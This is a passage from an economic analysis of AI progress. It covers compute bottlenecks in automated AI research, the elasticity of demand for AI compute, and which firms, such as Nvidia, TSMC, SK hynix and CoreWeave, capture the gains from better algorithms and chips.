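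Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments, work inside closed companies and most later tests at scale, so researchers used at least as much compute as the totals show. They may have needed less than these totals, since people with fewer chips would have planned experiments that used less compute.

The omissions help explain why innovations can look cheap even though developers spend billions. Publishing a good idea costs far less than finding out which of many ideas will work together in a frontier model. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion outside its final runs. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at 25% of peak speed, that would have bought about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to repeat the Transformer experiments 50 million times.

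### Whether researchers can replace chips

If a developer has too few chips for all its experiments, more or better researchers might make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and the elasticity is 2, developers use 2² = 4 times as much compute per researcher. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much, because compute is a poor replacement for people.

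The elasticity also determines what happens when researchers become plentiful but the number of chips stays the same. A standard formula for research effort, with elasticity σ and equal weights on compute C and labor L, is:

effort = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Starting from one unit of each and adding only labor gives these results:

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
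|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 (the limiting case of the formula) | 3.2× | 10× | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | unlimited |

Below an elasticity of 1, the fixed supply of chips sets a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

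They did this in two ways. The first measures compute as the number of operations. The second measures it as the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This assumes that when models become ten times larger, a realistic test of a new method does too.

| Data | Elasticity with plain compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
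|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two methods lead to opposite conclusions. One gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor easily replaces compute. The other gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

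The methods give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a single operation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could easily replace people. The other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share on compute even as this price rose, so they probably cannot do without it.

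The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error would not matter, since it would shift every observation equally, but a ratio that changed over time would matter a great deal. The assumption also means that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments in every year, although the second method works only if that number varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

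The first method uses better data, but its results are less stable than the two researchers suggest. They say all their checks give similar results, but calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, which is below 1, while their main estimate is above 1. Both later wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues in which they call the findings inconclusive. The group proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

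### AI models as researchers

Automation makes the elasticity more important because it can increase research labor much faster than hiring can. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Tadepalli reports that Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks Claude leads or whether those tasks limit the pace of progress.

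By mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. People still did most of the high-level planning, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

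AI systems that do research also run on chips, and those chips are then not available for the systems' experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Progress has sped up, but by less than one might expect from the figures for labor. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

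Estimates differ on how much faster labor must become to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that effect, or about a fortyfold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and interprets another forecasting model as implying about eightfold. If each doubling of labor speed raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, that percentage is 14% on Anthropic's estimate, 26% on the eightfold figure and 35% on the fivefold one.

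Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if that raised productivity fourfold, which the researchers consider very likely too high, each point raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), less than the 15% required.

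This puts current AI below the threshold, but the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve 3× a year and that research inputs grow equally fast. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10×, the same formula gives a threshold of 7% to 8%, so even a 9% effect would be enough. If productivity doubled instead of quadrupling, the effect would be only about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

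### Will compute hold research back?

Better algorithms do not by themselves let a developer run more frontier experiments. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result makes the experiments and the final run more efficient by the same factor. If the developer's research chips could repeat a third of the final run before, they can still repeat only a third. Cunningham and colleagues add that some improvements may help only in larger training runs, so an automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could discover methods it cannot yet use.

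Research chips already seem to be scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as agents remove other obstacles.

But AI systems that are good at research might need fewer experiments. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its models, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models from 2025. Agents can also catch bugs before they waste a training run, and look for improvements that take little compute to test.

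Learning more from small experiments would help too. A developer that can predict frontier results from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But that is a one-time gain, and in Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments removes the bottleneck only if researchers keep getting better at it. Some other gains have natural limits. For instance, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

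More chips would not remove every limit either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it. Additional chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't shorten this sequence, though faster chips would. A million AI researchers would also need to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work.

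Trammell distinguishes three outcomes, depending on how fast methods for dividing up research improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, these limits make no difference. If they improve more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and seeing when adding agents stops helping.

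In Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerates indefinitely in 49% of cases with chips and staff held fixed. This result is not conclusive, because the simulations include the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run experiments. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably lower the 49%, which Tadepalli does not regard as a probability.

Compute probably limits, at least partly, how much AI labor can speed up progress. Developers spend most of their research compute outside final training runs, and they quickly find uses for any that becomes free. But the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that more AI labor can still accelerate progress considerably before a shortage of chips cancels the benefit.

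### Chips as an input to both

The logarithmic shares of hardware and algorithms remain valid as an accounting of progress, because a reduction in training compute is real however much compute the experiments used. But the shares do not show what caused the reduction, and growth in research compute was part of the cause.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Cunningham and colleagues reason that if a developer divides its research budget efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its share of the contribution to research. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. Suppose that compute took the other two-thirds, and that staff, research compute and algorithmic efficiency all grew 3× a year. Two-thirds of algorithmic progress then came from additional research chips. With training compute growing 4× a year, the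 share of all progress that depends on chips rises from 56% to

(ln 4 + ⅔ × ln 3) / ln 12 ≈ 85%

How fast algorithms would have improved without the additional research chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between chips and staff. At an elasticity of exactly 1, algorithmic progress would have slowed from 3× a year to about 1.4×. Above 1, growth in staff would eventually have brought it back towards 3×, and below 1, it would have kept slowing. One of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates is above 1 and the other is below, so the evidence cannot yet show how much of the progress would have happened without those chips.

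Automation makes the contributions of computing power and algorithms even harder to separate, because money that developers used to spend on pay goes to chips that run research agents. In turn, when a better algorithm halves the compute each agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents.

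## What decides which firms keep the gains

A firm can produce much of the progress in AI and still make little money from it. Competition pushes prices down towards cost, so a firm keeps a large profit only while it controls something scarce that others need and cannot easily copy.

Suppose chips are the only cost of a job, and a new method cuts that cost from $10 to $4. If every developer knows the method, competition pushes the price towards $4 and customers keep the saving. If only one developer knows it, that developer can charge just under $10 and keep almost $6. If every developer knows it but only one company makes suitable chips, that company can raise its prices until the job costs nearly $10 again.

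### Innovators, imitators and the owners of what both need

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains why the profit from an innovation often goes to imitators or the owners of complementary assets instead of the innovator. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to sell the innovation, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Who profits depends mainly on how easily others can copy the innovation and on who controls those assets. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is easy to protect, but Teece's example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is an algorithm, the simplex method for linear programming.

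The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978 and soon left the business.

IBM's personal computer of 1981 used ordinary technology but sold extremely well. IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and it published enough technical information for other firms to write thousands of programs. Makers of compatible machines later took some of its market. Microsoft and Intel could sell all of them the operating systems and processors they needed.

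AI developers can only partly protect their training methods. Teece points out that a trade secret works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing the technology. A developer that runs its model on its own servers meets this condition, because customers see only the model's answers. But researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and rivals can train their own models on those answers.

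The complementary assets in AI include chips, electricity, data and access to customers. Teece expected general-purpose assets to be easy to obtain, so their owners would have little bargaining power. AI chips are general-purpose in the sense that any developer can use them, but their makers still have bargaining power when chip factories are running at capacity.

### How better algorithms change spending on chips

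Better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, but they also make AI cheaper, so customers buy more of it. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity customers buy by about 2%.

Suppose efficiency rises by a factor A while the price of chips stays the same. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/A as much as before, and demand for it grows by a factor of A^e. Each unit takes only 1/A as many operations, so spending on compute changes by a factor of

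A^e / A = A^(e−1)

If efficiency triples, the results are:

| Elasticity | Effective compute bought | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 58% of the old level |
| 1 | 3× | 100% |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 173% |

Spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The formula also applies when chips give more operations per dollar, because developers care about how much effective compute a dollar buys.

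The economist William Stanley Jevons described the best-known historical case in 1865. Steam engines had become more efficient, yet Britain was burning more coal. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) explains that efficient engines made factory goods and transport cheaper, and demand for these grew enough to outweigh the coal saved on each unit. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

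Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use, though by less than engineers would expect. More efficient cars mostly reduce fuel use, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. The coal example therefore shows only that efficiency can raise consumption.

The formula also assumes that compute is the customer's whole cost of AI. If compute is instead half the price of an AI service, and staff and other costs are the rest, tripling efficiency lowers the price by only a third. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.84 times as much of the service, but each unit needs a third of the compute, so spending on compute falls to 61% of its old level. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models future energy use, assumes low elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 because compute and electricity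 are a small part of the value of AI services.

### Whether demand for AI responds strongly enough

Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's efficient models triggered a fall in Nvidia's share price, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would probably increase spending on compute. Better algorithms make large training runs more attractive, because each run produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper relative to human labor, so employers may move spending from wages to AI. About 60% of US output goes to employees and about 0.6% to computing hardware. If AI could do all human work, spending on compute could grow 100-fold even without economic growth.

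Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly, so better algorithms do not always reduce spending. This does not show that better algorithms caused the increase. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5 and efficiency tripled each year, spending would still rise if other causes increased demand by more than 73% a year.

Epoch AI also describes how more efficient algorithms could reduce total compute use. As computers became cheaper, US spending on them rose to about 1% of output by 2000, then declined as a share because most people who wanted a computer or phone had one, and a second phone was of little use. If AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot, demand could level off in the same way, and a method that halved the compute needed would mostly halve the compute used.

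*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) rejects this comparison for reasoning models, arguing that their demand for compute has no natural limit because more compute keeps giving better answers. But the gains from longer reasoning level off for any one model, and many customers do not want the best answer. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured which models customers used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. On an index where the best model scored above 0.7, the models used for translation averaged 0.32 and those used for programming averaged 0.51. Better models are therefore likely to create much more new demand in programming than in translation.

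*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives some support to the argument that efficiency encourages larger training runs. It models a developer without competitors. Each customer will pay only for a model above some minimum quality, so a better model attracts more customers but costs more to train and run. If willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, and chips improve 1.37× a year and algorithms 3×, the most profitable training budget grows by at most about 4.1× a year.

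Hao and Merrill conclude that actual growth of 5× a year is too fast, but that figure is for operations, and their limit applies to dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5× a year, which is within the limit. The spending may still be unprofitable, because their model gives only an upper bound and competition would reduce what a developer can charge. If chips stopped improving, the limit would fall to 3× a year, below the actual growth in costs.

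The elasticity itself is hard to measure. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, which holds the quality of the model constant. They found an elasticity of 1.11. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared different models on the same marketplace and found about 0.7. Hull and Sattath list three estimates for cloud computing. The last column applies the formula to each estimate:

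| What customers were buying | Elasticity | Spending on compute after efficiency triples |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | 125% |
| Cloud computing, several types of virtual machine | 0.63–0.94 | 67–94% |
| Cloud computing at fixed and fluctuating prices | about 0.5 | 58% |
| One open-weight model from different hosts | 1.11 | 113% |
| Different AI models on one marketplace | about 0.7 | 72% |

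The 1.11 estimate almost certainly overstates the response of the whole market, because a customer who moves to a cheaper host of the same model increases that host's sales but not total use. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, which would put spending anywhere from 70% to 181% of its old level.

The elasticity of 0.7 may be too low for a single model. Expensive models may have advantages that the data do not record, which would make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 could also earn more by raising its price, so few sellers should be in that position for long. But this estimate also includes customers who switch between models, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower.

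Long-term trends give a much higher elasticity, but they overstate the effect of price. From February 2024 to October 2026, weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion, while the price of a given quality of model fell about 71% a year. If the fall in price had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 2.9. But models also became capable of new work during those years, and by 2026 coding and general-purpose agents were among OpenRouter's largest users.

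Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably does not hold in the short run but may over several years, because firms take time to find uses for cheaper AI. The measurements support that view. Lower prices alone have probably not been enough to make better algorithms profitable for chip suppliers. New capabilities matter more because they raise demand at any price.

### The likely winners from each source of progress

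Combining Teece's framework with the elasticity formula suggests who should profit from each kind of progress:

| Source of progress | Likely winners | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Chip suppliers and the richest developers | Chips are scarce and few rivals can afford enough of them |
| Algorithms that everyone shares | Users | Competition lowers prices |
| Secret algorithms | The developer that owns them | Rivals cannot copy them |
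| Scale-dependent algorithms | Large developers and chip suppliers together | The benefit requires many chips |
| Better data | Its owners and collectors | Nobody else can supply the same data |

When progress comes from more compute, developers have to buy more chips, and the rising cost drives some of them out. Suppose customers pay all developers together $4 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. That is enough to cover training for eight developers if staying at the frontier costs each of them $500 million a year, but only two if it costs $2 billion. Those two may still earn little if they undercut each other's prices.

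An algorithm that everyone shares gives no developer an advantage. Businesses that use AI face the same problem. Jacobides (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* that when firms can all make the same savings, they come under pressure to pass some of them on. One consultancy director told researchers that market research jobs were going for a fifth or less of their former price.

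Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled a market in which one company owns a general AI model and two competing firms adapt it with their own data, as providers of legal assistants do. As compute becomes cheaper, consumers and the model's owner gain, but the two firms may earn less because both can improve their products more easily, which can intensify competition between them. An algorithm that made the model cheaper to adapt and run should have much the same effect. The result depends on there being only one model owner, and competition between owners would shift more of the gain to consumers.

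A secret algorithm benefits its owner and can be worse for chip suppliers than a shared one. In the $10 job example, an owner who keeps charging almost $10 attracts no additional demand, so its spending on chips falls by 60%. If the method spreads and the price falls to $4, demand may grow enough to offset that drop. The owner might also cut prices to win customers from rivals, which makes the outcome for chip suppliers less clear.

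Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute favour large developers even when everyone knows them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a developer had ten times its rival's compute and both switched from LSTMs to Transformers, its lead in effective compute would grow from tenfold to about 25-fold, measured in the compute an LSTM would need. That gives developers a stronger reason to buy chips, so chip suppliers share in the gain. The advantages of later innovations have grown much less with compute, so this effect is smaller today.

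Data is valuable to its owner only if others cannot collect something equivalent. Jacobides gives the example of a distributor that has linked years of repair records to its stock system, which helps an engineer find a part and get it delivered. A rival with the same AI model but inconsistent records cannot offer this. Companies that recruit experts to write training data, such as Mercor, are in a weaker position, because competitors can hire the same experts.

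A developer can also gain an advantage from the use of its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a business that gets better at adapting a particular model as customers use it, which makes the business more likely to stay with that model when a competing one appears. If what the business has learned works equally well with the new model, the original developer finds it harder to keep the business as a customer. The developer's advantage therefore comes from experience that businesses cannot transfer to a competing model, and a large volume of usage data does not guarantee this advantage.

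Demand for chips can also depend on the supply of data. In Hao and Merrill's model, a developer that has run out of new data has no reason to train a larger model, so if chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, it spends half as much on training. But doubling the available data would raise the most profitable level of training spending about fourfold, because a larger dataset justifies a larger model. Chip suppliers can therefore gain from new sources of data, while data owners gain most when data is the scarcer input.

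### When the map fails

Under long contracts, the firm that benefits from progress may not be the one that would benefit at current prices. Suppose a developer has agreed to rent chips for five years, efficiency triples, and the elasticity is only 0.5. The developer would like to cut its spending to 58% of what it was, but it still has to pay the agreed rent. It bears the loss until the contract ends, unless it can find another use for the chips or rent them out.

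Suppliers sometimes take back part of the risk that demand for computing will be lower than expected, to encourage customers to build. Jacobides reports that Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for land, power and buildings at a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease capacity for 20 years. It has also committed up to $32 billion under agreements with specialist cloud providers. These arrangements help Nvidia sell chips now, but it will bear more of the loss if demand falls short.

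When chips are scarce, contracts can work in the buyer's favour. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes how Nvidia and the large cloud companies have long-term agreements with the chip manufacturer TSMC and with memory makers, on terms that new entrants cannot quickly get. Suppliers ration their output instead of raising prices as high as buyers would pay, perhaps because they want the market to grow. The article concludes that the profits from scarcity go to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. But if the contract price is far below what computing is worth, a buyer with guaranteed supply also keeps part of that profit.

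Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, makes it harder to separate the firms that profit from computing power from those that profit from better algorithms. Google designs chips, runs data centres, develops models and sells applications. A better algorithm might reduce the number of chips it needs while making its applications more profitable, so the company as a whole could gain either way. The OECD finds that developers still compete strongly over models, but warns that control of computing power, data and skills is concentrated and that vertical integration is increasing.

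A company with several roles can also use one to gain an advantage in another. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model and also sells an application that competes with its customers' products. If the developer gives those customers slower or less capable service, some users move to its own application, but it loses access fees from customers who leave. This is profitable when application profit margins are high, access fees are low and customers cannot easily switch. In that case, even an algorithm that lowers everyone's costs may not help independent applications. However, the analysis includes only one developer, and software that sends requests to several competing AI models makes such tactics less profitable.

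Scarcity itself can also end. In the short run, the number of chips is fixed, so a change in demand affects their price. If all chips stay in use, the price of using one changes by a factor of

A^(1 − 1/e)

when efficiency rises by A. For a tripling of efficiency and an elasticity of 1.5, the price rises by 44%, and whoever already owns chips gains. As factories expand, competition can bring the price back down, and the gain comes from selling 73% more chips at the old price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price instead falls to a third of its old level at first, because owners have to attract enough new work to keep all their chips busy.

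How soon chip supply can catch up depends on the factories. According to Silicon Continent, AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production process in 2025 and are forecast to take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Until now, AI companies could get more chips by displacing phones and other products. At 90%, displacing everything else would add only about 11% more AI chips, so further growth would depend mainly on new factories and better manufacturing.

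## What chip suppliers earn and how exposed they are to better algorithms

CoreWeave buys AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, and rents them to developers. It is the best-known of the specialist cloud providers, often called neoclouds. According to figures in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026), CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion from July to September 2026. Of each dollar, 52 cents went on depreciation and amortisation, which is mainly the cost of chips and servers spread over the years they are used. Buildings, electricity, staff and other running costs took 42 cents, leaving only 6 cents of operating profit. Interest on CoreWeave's debts came to 23 cents, so the company made a loss.

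Most of those 52 cents pay for hardware that CoreWeave has already bought. If all 52 cents had gone to Nvidia, it would have kept about 39 cents as gross profit at its current margin and paid 13 cents to its own suppliers. The real amounts are smaller because server makers and construction firms also get a share.

### Margins along the chain

Nvidia's suppliers have very high margins too. TSMC manufactures its processors, and SK hynix is one of the makers of the fast memory stacked beside them. The table shows results for each company's latest quarter, which ended in October 2026 for Nvidia and in September for the others.

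| Company | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | about 26% (estimate) | 6% |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| SK hynix | about $79 billion | above 80% | 80% |

The Nvidia figures come from the company's results, published on 17 November 2026, and TSMC's margins come from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion. Operating profit is what remains after further costs, so its gross margin must be above 80%. The CoreWeave estimate subtracts depreciation and Tunguz's figure for data-centre rent from revenue. TSMC and SK hynix also supply makers of phones and other products, so not all of their profit comes from AI.

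Tunguz divides the gross profit from an AI application differently, with 40% going to the application's seller, 24% to the company that runs the model and 28% to the neocloud. This division does not list chip suppliers, but the neocloud's 28% is counted before depreciation, so it includes the money that pays for the chips. Subtracting depreciation at CoreWeave's rate reduces the neocloud's share to below 10%.

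Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips alongside many other cloud services, so their accounts do not show what they earn from AI chips alone. They can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave, and Google also avoids paying Nvidia's margin when it uses its own chips. Their margins on AI computing could therefore be much higher than CoreWeave's.

### Why the margins are so high

The effect of scarcity is clearest in memory chips. SK hynix's revenue rose 328% in a year and its operating profit rose 632%, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Its operating margin rose from 47% to 80%, and the figures imply that its costs rose only about 63%. If costs are a rough guide to output, SK hynix was charging about 2.6 times as much per unit as a year earlier, though part of that increase may reflect a shift to more valuable kinds of memory.

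SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, because new plants take years to build and the latest production processes are increasingly difficult. The company wants customers to sign long contracts, so it benefits if they believe this. But customers have acted on the same expectation by signing long-term agreements that already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

TSMC's revenue for the quarter exceeded the $44.6–45.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026) it had forecast in July. Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it was shipping more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026). TSMC forecast revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion for the following quarter (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026).

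Nvidia relies on the same scarce factories and memory, but it orders early and in huge amounts, so a rival with an equally good chip design would still have to find someone to make it. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia's software and networking also protect its margin. Programmers have written a lot of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Jacobides notes that customers who switched chips had to rework it. Nvidia sells complete racks in which its own networking joins 72 processors into one system. For a developer racing to release a model, spending a few months getting another system to work could cost more than Nvidia's margin.

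Nvidia's suppliers may now be taking some of that margin. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, with a gross margin of 71–72%, which means its costs would rise about 27% while revenue rises 12%. Higher memory prices are a likely reason, though a new generation of chips can also be expensive to make at first. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If Nvidia raises prices, cloud providers and developers will bear more of the cost.

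### What it costs to rent a chip

Rental contracts are mostly private, but disclosed prices were rising in 2026. Anthropic's securities filing showed that it had paid up to $13 per chip-hour for short-term computing. A reasonable assumption for the older chips that Chinese developers used in 2024 and 2025 was $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

CoreWeave quotes its prices per megawatt of capacity per year. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws 150 to 180 kilowatts, or between 2.1 and 2.5 kilowatts for each chip. Assuming that customers pay for every hour of the year, the prices convert as follows:

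| CoreWeave's prices in late 2026 | Per megawatt per year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average for capacity already in use | about $9 million | $2.10–2.60 |
| New contracts of four or five years | $20–25 million | $4.80–7.10 |
| Highest price its chief executive mentioned | over $40 million | over $9.50–11.40 |

The first two rows overstate how much the price of computing has risen, because CoreWeave's existing capacity includes older chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a megawatt of them is worth more. In the last two rows, the higher price is probably for short rentals. If so, customers are paying about twice as much for computing they can have immediately, which suggests that they and CoreWeave expect the shortage to ease within a few years.

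Prices rose even though supply was growing fast, because demand has so far grown faster. The neoclouds that work with Nvidia were on track to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE.

### The DeepSeek test

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that developers would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

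Nvidia's sales of data-centre products kept growing:

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2024 | $30.8 billion | 112% |
| August to October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 66% |
| August to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 110% |

(The middle row is calculated from the other two and the growth rate in the last.)

Nvidia's growth was slower in the first year after R1, but DeepSeek may not have been the reason. Nvidia was growing from a much larger base and had largely lost the Chinese market for its data-centre chips. Its total revenue growth then rose from 62% in the quarter to October 2025 to 73% in the next quarter.

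Sales in the first months after the crash are weak evidence, because customers had ordered many of those chips before it. In November 2024, Nvidia already planned to start shipping its Blackwell chips that winter and to increase production through the following year, according to ABC News' *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips*. Buyers' later plans are more informative. By November 2025, when the largest cloud companies had had months to study DeepSeek's methods, their projected capital spending had reached about $600 billion, over $200 billion more than at the start of the year, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call in Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*.

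So an efficient model did not quickly shrink the market for chips, as some had feared. But the episode does not prove that cheaper AI by itself raises spending on chips, because Nvidia's sales fit an elasticity above or below 1 equally well. Suppose that algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, or 9× over the two years in the table, while data-centre revenue rose 3.5-fold. With an elasticity of 1.5, the efficiency gain would have tripled spending, and other causes would have added only about 16%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would have cut spending to a third, and other causes would have had to raise demand more than tenfold. New abilities, such as those of coding agents, might have done that.

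Nvidia's share price is an even poorer guide to demand. The company was worth more than $5 trillion in August 2026 and $3.7 trillion on 18 November, the day after it reported that revenue had doubled. The fall was more than twice as large as the one DeepSeek triggered, although sales were at a record high. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left, though he returned within a week, and investors were worried about how the company was financing its customers.

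### Custom chips and algorithms for other hardware

Nvidia's high margin gives its largest customers a strong reason to design their own chips. A product that Nvidia sells for $100 costs it about $25 to supply. A cloud company could spend twice that to manufacture the same amount of computing power and still save about $50. At that rate, if designing the chip costs $3 billion, the company has to replace $6 billion of Nvidia purchases to break even, which is easy for the biggest cloud companies but impossible for a small one.

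Google has its own TPUs, Amazon has its Trainium chips, Meta has its MTIA chips, and Microsoft is also developing chips. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia almighty* that OpenAI says its new Jalapeno chip outperforms Nvidia's hardware on some workloads.

The evidence that custom chips are reducing Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, is mixed. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers had grown 13% in a quarter, while revenue from other data-centre customers had grown 25%. In *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, Tunguz (2026) asked whether custom chips would eventually slow demand from the biggest buyers. The next quarter, hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion, up about 23% from the $49 billion that Fortune (2026) reported for the previous quarter, while spending by everyone else grew about 19%.

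Custom chips could still hurt Nvidia, but the effect on its sales and prices may not be visible until the chip shortage ends. While chips are scarce, a company that makes its own may also buy every Nvidia chip it can get, so custom chips add to the total supply without replacing Nvidia's.

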